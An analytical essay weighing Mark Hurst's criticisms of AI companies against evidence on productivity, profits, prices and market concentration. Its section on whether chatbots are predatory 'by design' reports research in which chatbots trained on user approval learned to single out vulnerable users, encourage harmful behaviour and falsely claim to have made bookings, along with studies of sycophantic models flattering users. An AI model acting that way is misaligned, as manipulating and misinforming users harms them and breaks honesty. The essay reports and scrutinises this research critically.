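Hurst also objects to companies adding AI to products whose users never asked for it. In *What's eating Google?*, a May 2024 episode of Techtonic, Hurst (2024) discussed the "bizarre new AI features" that Google had announced the week before. One was AI Overviews, which puts a generated summary above the links in search results. The episode's playlist quotes Samantha Cole of the news site 404 Media, who searched for foods that end in "um" and got a list of three-letter foods, including eel and cow. A listener who searched for fruits ending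 in "um" during the broadcast reported getting "plum". Google offered a filter that showed only web links, but hid it under a tab labelled "More". Hurst had written the year before that people want a search engine to be a simple, useful tool that neither steals their data nor favours its owner's products.

Usage figures mean much less when AI is the default, because anyone who sees an AI summary on the way to a link can count as a user. Hurst (2024), in *Surviving the customer experience winter*, complained that technology companies measure success by increased usage rather than by any benefit to customers.

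Wide use is still evidence of some benefit, since people who keep returning to a tool they are free to ignore presumably get something from it. Use at work is now common, though much of it is light. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year as of August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. But employees are not always free to ignore it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Frequency is also a poor guide to value, since a person who uses a chatbot once a year may catch a serious mistake with it, while a daily user may save only two minutes a day.

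Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. These opinions can mislead. In early studies of code-completion tools, for example, programmers thought well of the tools, but researchers measured modest gains or none.

### From more code to more profit

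Hurst's 2023 columns do not deny that AI can make companies more productive. He conceded that the talk of higher margins and lost jobs "may be valid" but complained that it left out customers. Productivity studies therefore test the industry's promise more than his own predictions. They are still relevant to whether customers benefit, because extra output helps them only if it reaches them and they have a use for it.

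Some of the most detailed evidence comes from programming. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within twelve months. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that pass review and enter the product. The technology chief and his colleagues tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by using developers whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group.

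The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. AI probably did not cause all of that increase. He et al.'s main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

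Colleagues struggled to check all this code. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while AI reviewed 84%. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring. Over nine months, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, which is about $19 per pull request. That is small beside an engineer's salary, so the tool's cost alone would not cancel the gain. It is less certain whether the added code was worth having, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not show this.

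*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reached users, based on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that the tools together raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. The gains shrink even more for agents that write code alongside the developer. IT Brew gives increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases. App stores received more new apps, but total downloads did not rise to match.

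Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks such as reviewing and testing. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, let output be *Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *A* is the AI's contribution and *H* the human one. The exponent −3 gives an elasticity of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, increases *Y* only from 1 to about 1.24, and no amount of AI can raise it past 1.26 unless people do more too. The equal weights are arbitrary, but with any weights the human contribution limits output. Better AI could raise that limit by taking over some of the reviewing and testing.

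*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 80% of those who used AI at work thought it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. That share was about the same as the year before, even though more organisations were using AI on a large scale. Customer service leaders had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, and Gartner found that 24% could show a positive financial return. The "fatter bonuses for execs" that Hurst foresaw in 2023 have therefore been slow to arrive at many companies that use AI, whatever the companies that sell it have gained.

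In McKinsey's survey, 47% of middle managers and ordinary employees reported at least one strain from AI, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

Customers may benefit even when profits stay flat, because a company can pass its savings on through lower prices or quicker service. Tinkoff and colleagues list customer satisfaction among the improvements respondents reported most often. But more than 70% of the AI users in the survey were executives or senior managers, so this is largely management's opinion of what customers think.

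## Who does Hurst think gains from AI hype, and is that right?

Hurst thinks the gains go to the owners of the largest technology companies and their biggest investors, at the expense of the people who use AI. He is right that some owners have done extremely well, though the most profitable seller may be a chip maker he doesn't usually criticize. His claim that everyone else loses is weaker, because the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen steeply. His most serious charge, that chatbots prey on vulnerable users "by design", is based on a real effect of training but not on evidence of intent.

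### Why Hurst blames the companies

At the end of "AI plus whatever", Hurst told readers to look past the chatbots to the companies that run them. He expected AI to help Microsoft spy on people, and warned that its chatbot would watch every keystroke, click and facial expression. He also expected AI to make Google more predatory, and said nobody could yet imagine the problems that Facebook, Amazon and Apple would cause.

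Hurst found support in *Chokepoint Capitalism*, a book by Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow, who had been his guest on Techtonic that week. The book is about monopolies, where buyers face a single seller, and monopsonies, where workers or suppliers face a single buyer. A company in either position can set the terms because the people it deals with have no alternative. If it must also keep growing, it can take more of their money, data or work. Hurst concluded from the book that such concentration is worse for everyone "except a handful of owners and major investors".

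His prediction about Microsoft was partly right. In May 2024 the company announced Recall, a Windows feature that saves searchable images of the user's screen every few seconds. Microsoft made it optional after security experts objected, and the images stay on the user's own computer, so Recall does not go as far as Hurst feared. The notes to *What if no one wants AI?* (2024), an episode of WFMU's Techtonic, give a clearer example. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had apparently started training AI on its users' data before it updated its terms of service, and the setting that allowed this was on by default.

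Hurst contrasts Big Tech's platforms with Mastodon, WFMU's comment board and his own members' forum as evidence that the technology itself is not to blame. But these communities are also small, and people may behave better among regulars, whoever owns the site. The comparison also applies poorly to AI, because a radio station can afford to run a comment board but not to train a leading AI model. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The cost of the technology is therefore one reason for the concentration of power, which makes the two harder to separate than Hurst suggests.

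Concentration can also do harm when nobody behaves badly. The notes to WFMU's *Radio is the future, feat. Lori Emerson* (2026) link to a Wired article about a Microsoft outage that November, from which businesses, schools and hospitals learned "what it means to rely on a single company's systems". The outage is some of the best support for Hurst's argument because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

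### Are chatbots predatory "by design"?

In Creative Good's *The real threat posed by AI chatbots* (2025), Hurst discussed press reports of people who had developed delusions while using ChatGPT. When Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, ChatGPT told him he would not fall.

Hurst was careful at first about what such cases prove. He wrote that ChatGPT might just be what is at hand when someone has a breakdown, amplifying an existing problem rather than causing it. He quoted Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media, who saw no sign that AI had caused these people's troubles but worried about its effect on those prone to them. This is a sensible reading of a handful of anecdotes. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so some will fall ill while using it even if it does no harm. A causal claim therefore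 needs a comparison with similar people who did not use it.

Hurst drops this caution a few paragraphs later, when he cites *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a November 2024 paper by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, and concludes that language models are "predatory toward the vulnerable – by design".

Williams and his colleagues studied what would happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on its users' approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. They trained small, openly available models to get high ratings from users simulated by other language models, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who welcomed the encouragement, and to claim that it had made bookings when it had not. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation,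 it learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the others. Extra safety training and automatic filters helped in some settings, but in others they made the manipulation subtler.

A little arithmetic shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose that manipulating a vulnerable user raises the chatbot's rating by *g*, while trying it on anyone else lowers the rating by *l*. If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, manipulation pays only when 0.02*g* is greater than 0.98*l*, so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If it can tell them apart from what they write, it can manipulate the 2% and lose nothing with the rest. Any gain at all then raises its average rating. (In practice, rare cases also give training less to work with, so the chatbot may take longer to learn the trick.)

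Nobody in the experiment told the model to look for vulnerable people. It learned to do so as a side effect of being rewarded for approval, and the researchers published the result as a warning. Hurst leaves out this condition when he writes that language models in general "are built to target" people who can be manipulated. The experiment covered only models trained this way on simulated users, and it did not test ChatGPT.

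Hurst could have used a better example from two months before he wrote. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, then withdrew it within days after complaints. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened its protection against flattery. Some of its testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials liked the new version. OpenAI seems to have put growth ahead of caution, but its quick reversal suggests negligence more than a plan to prey on vulnerable people.

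Later research suggests the problem extends well beyond a vulnerable few. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving somebody. After a brief exchange with a flattering model, people were less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced they were right. They also trusted such models more. A company guided by its users' ratings will therefore tend to make the problem worse, even if nobody there wants to.

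Hurst's claim about design is easier to defend if it means that companies keep using a method whose harm they can foresee. A position paper on AI and well-being, *Position* (2026), calls sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users) "a predictable failure mode" of training on preferences that reward affirmation. But such training may not be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found sycophancy in models before any feedback training, and a later check that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users think sycophancy is a deliberate way to keep them engaged, while others blame the training process or users themselves. These opinions tell us little about what the companies intended.

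In Creative Good's *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans* (30 October 2026), Hurst describes a prankster who talked gibberish to an AI job interviewer until its avatar scowled and called the conversation "pathetic". Hurst took this as a sign that trillion-dollar companies now feel safe showing their contempt for the public. But he does not say who made the interviewer, or show that anyone programmed it to sneer. In 2025 he had blamed the same few owners for chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. If he counts both flattery and insults as evidence of the owners' bad character, it is hard to see what chatbot behaviour he would count as evidence against it.

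### The collapse that did not come

The Techtonic episode of 23 September 2024 was about what would happen if nobody wanted AI. According to its description on WFMU's site, the bubble of hype was "showing signs of impending collapse", and the first part of the show was titled "The AI bubble is ready to pop". Hurst's evidence included a study in which people were less inclined to buy a product if its description mentioned AI, and a sceptical Goldman Sachs report called *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* He also listed a $10,000 "smart" basketball hoop in a Manhattan park, which had lost its internet connection within a week while two friends played at an ordinary hoop nearby. Ed Zitron made the firmest prediction, that the boom "will ultimately collapse".

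More than two years later it had not. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The same month, the news agency Xinhua reported that quarterly revenue at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Some consumers may well avoid a vacuum cleaner that advertises AI, but this was a poor predictor of business spending on chatbots and chips.

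Zitron said "ultimately" without giving a date, so he may still be right. The description's "impending" and "ready to pop" imply a near date, and as forecasts about investment they were wrong. Nvidia was worth roughly $3 trillion when the episode aired and more than $5 trillion by August 2026. Hurst has a better case if the description referred only to public enthusiasm, since many Americans have turned against the data centers that AI needs.

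The accounts also show who is making money. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion, or about 56 cents for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents for every dollar of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. At least in that quarter, Anthropic spent everything its customers paid on running and expanding the business, and much of it went to suppliers of computing. Those suppliers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among Hurst's usual five companies, but Nvidia is not one of the five.

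Hurst later brought up Nvidia in Creative Good's *The end of the world and our chance to stop it* (2026). He quoted the historian William Dalrymple, who compares Big Tech with the East India Company and points out that Nvidia's value roughly equals Germany's gross domestic product. Comparing those two figures makes Nvidia look bigger than it is, because GDP is what a country produces in one year, while a company's market value reflects the profits investors expect over many years. Four quarters like Nvidia's latest would bring in about $463 billion, less than a tenth of Germany's GDP of roughly $5 trillion.

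### Can a bubble make investors rich?

Hurst says both that AI enriches investors and that AI is a bubble. Both claims can be true if they refer to different investors at different times. In a bubble, a share costs more than the company's future profits can justify. Suppose one investor buys a share at $10 and sells it to another at $50, and the price then falls to $20. The first investor has made $40 and the second has lost $30. Of the first investor's gain, $10 came from the company becoming more valuable and $30 came from the second investor. Charlie Stross's account of hucksters and panicky investors, which Hurst quoted in 2023, describes the same transfer.

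Suppliers can also profit from a bubble without selling shares. Nvidia gets paid when it delivers its chips, whether or not the buyer earns the money back. Its 56% margin is therefore good evidence that some owners are gaining. But the margin is almost no help in judging whether there is a bubble, because Nvidia's profits would look much the same either way until customers stopped ordering. Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is better evidence of the risk, since it equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company can afford that only if it keeps growing very fast, and its growth had already slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

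If a crash comes, many small savers will lose money too, because they own shares in these companies through pension and index funds. Hurst's framing of Big Tech "versus the rest of us" doesn't obviously account for these savers, who are on both sides.

### What falling prices do for users

Users have gained more than Hurst acknowledges. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, 750 times less. A company with a secure monopoly would have little reason to pass on such savings, so the fall suggests that AI developers still compete hard for customers.

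Many users still pay more in total. The estimate tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, but the newest models can cost more than the ones they replace, and people use them more as they improve. At the software company whose developers doubled their output, the monthly bill per developer for its main AI tool also rose about twentyfold. Hurst could also reply that search and social media are free, but he thinks people give up their data and attention in exchange. Low prices do not answer that complaint, though they do show that the benefits of AI have not gone only to "a handful of owners".

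### "A normal technology"

By November 2026 Hurst was describing a more ordinary future for AI than his columns might suggest. In a podcast interview, Plutopia News Network's *Mark Hurst* (2026), he said he occasionally used AI for searches and checked the results against the original sources. He worried about dependence on chatbots, AI's environmental impact and a speculative investment bubble. Co-host Jon Lebkowsky suggested that useful AI tools would last even if the inflated expectations collapsed.

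Hurst seems close to this view. He told the hosts that AI would run on people's own computers and become "a normal technology like anything else". He expected the public to remember Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg with loathing, and hoped for different leaders and "a different system". These remarks are hard to reconcile with his June 2025 column, which called the promises made about AI "nothing but a con", but they fit his older argument that the companies are the problem.

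Running AI locally would address some of Hurst's concerns. A model on a person's own machine need not send anything to its maker, and the maker cannot take it away. Replika's users found that they could lose a companion hosted on somebody else's server. People can already run smaller models locally, but somebody has to train them first. Meta, Zuckerberg's company, did as much as anyone to make local AI practical when it released its Llama models for download in 2023. Local AI may weaken the companies' hold over users but still leave the companies to decide what gets built.

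Hurst's own rules run into the same difficulty. In Creative Good's *When is it OK to use AI?* (2026), he says he will use AI occasionally if it does not harm him, does not waste water and power, and does not "feed data or money to the oligarchs". In practice he asks an occasional question through a privacy-protecting service such as Duck.ai or Proton's Lumo. His 2023 rule was about whether the user could check the answer, while this one is mostly about who profits. Lumo fits the rule fairly well because it runs openly available models on Proton's own servers. Duck.ai fits less well because, although it hides the user's identity, it has relied partly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and presumably pays those companies for them.

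### Hurst's remedies

Most of what Hurst proposed in 2026 was for individuals and small groups. He urged readers to leave the big platforms if they could. WFMU's *Let's all ridicule AI* (2026) recommended mockery as a way to stay sane, and in November the media scholar Lori Emerson argued on Techtonic that radio, which does not spy on its listeners, is the future. In his September column on Creative Good, Hurst called a frontal assault on the oligarchs "impossible" because they had a near-monopoly on money, political power and technical ability. He hoped democracy would solve the problem but thought it would take "a generation or two". In the meantime, he wrote, people could build communities face to face, and he invited readers to do so at his Gel conference and to sign up before the price went up.

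Nine weeks later he was much more hopeful. The Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and in Creative Good's *A path opens* (2026) Hurst called the election a referendum against the leaders of Silicon Valley, who had allied themselves with President Trump. "We're going to win," he wrote, though he said this was the view "from my corner". AI was a real issue in the campaign. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents did not think it was good to build data centers rapidly, and 77% worried that the centers would raise their electricity rates. But people can object to higher electricity bills without having a view on monopoly power, and midterm elections are about many issues besides technology.

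In the same column, Hurst offers two companies as models. Mohonk Mountain House, a resort in New York State, follows Quaker values such as simplicity and stewardship, and the manufacturer Gund has had no layoffs in 75 years. Families own both companies, so a few people control each one, just as Zuckerberg controls Meta through special voting shares. Hurst admires how the families use that control. Mohonk differs from Meta partly because of its owners' values and partly because an unhappy guest can easily stay at another hotel.

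This suggests that the power to worry about is a company's power over people who cannot leave. Communities and conferences, however worthwhile they are, do little to reduce it. Competition law could reduce it, as could rules that let users take their data and contacts to a rival service. Hurst told Plutopia News Network that he favours meaningful regulation and distributed technology, which fit his diagnosis better than ridicule does. But in his 2026 columns he writes much more about Gel than about what that regulation should contain.
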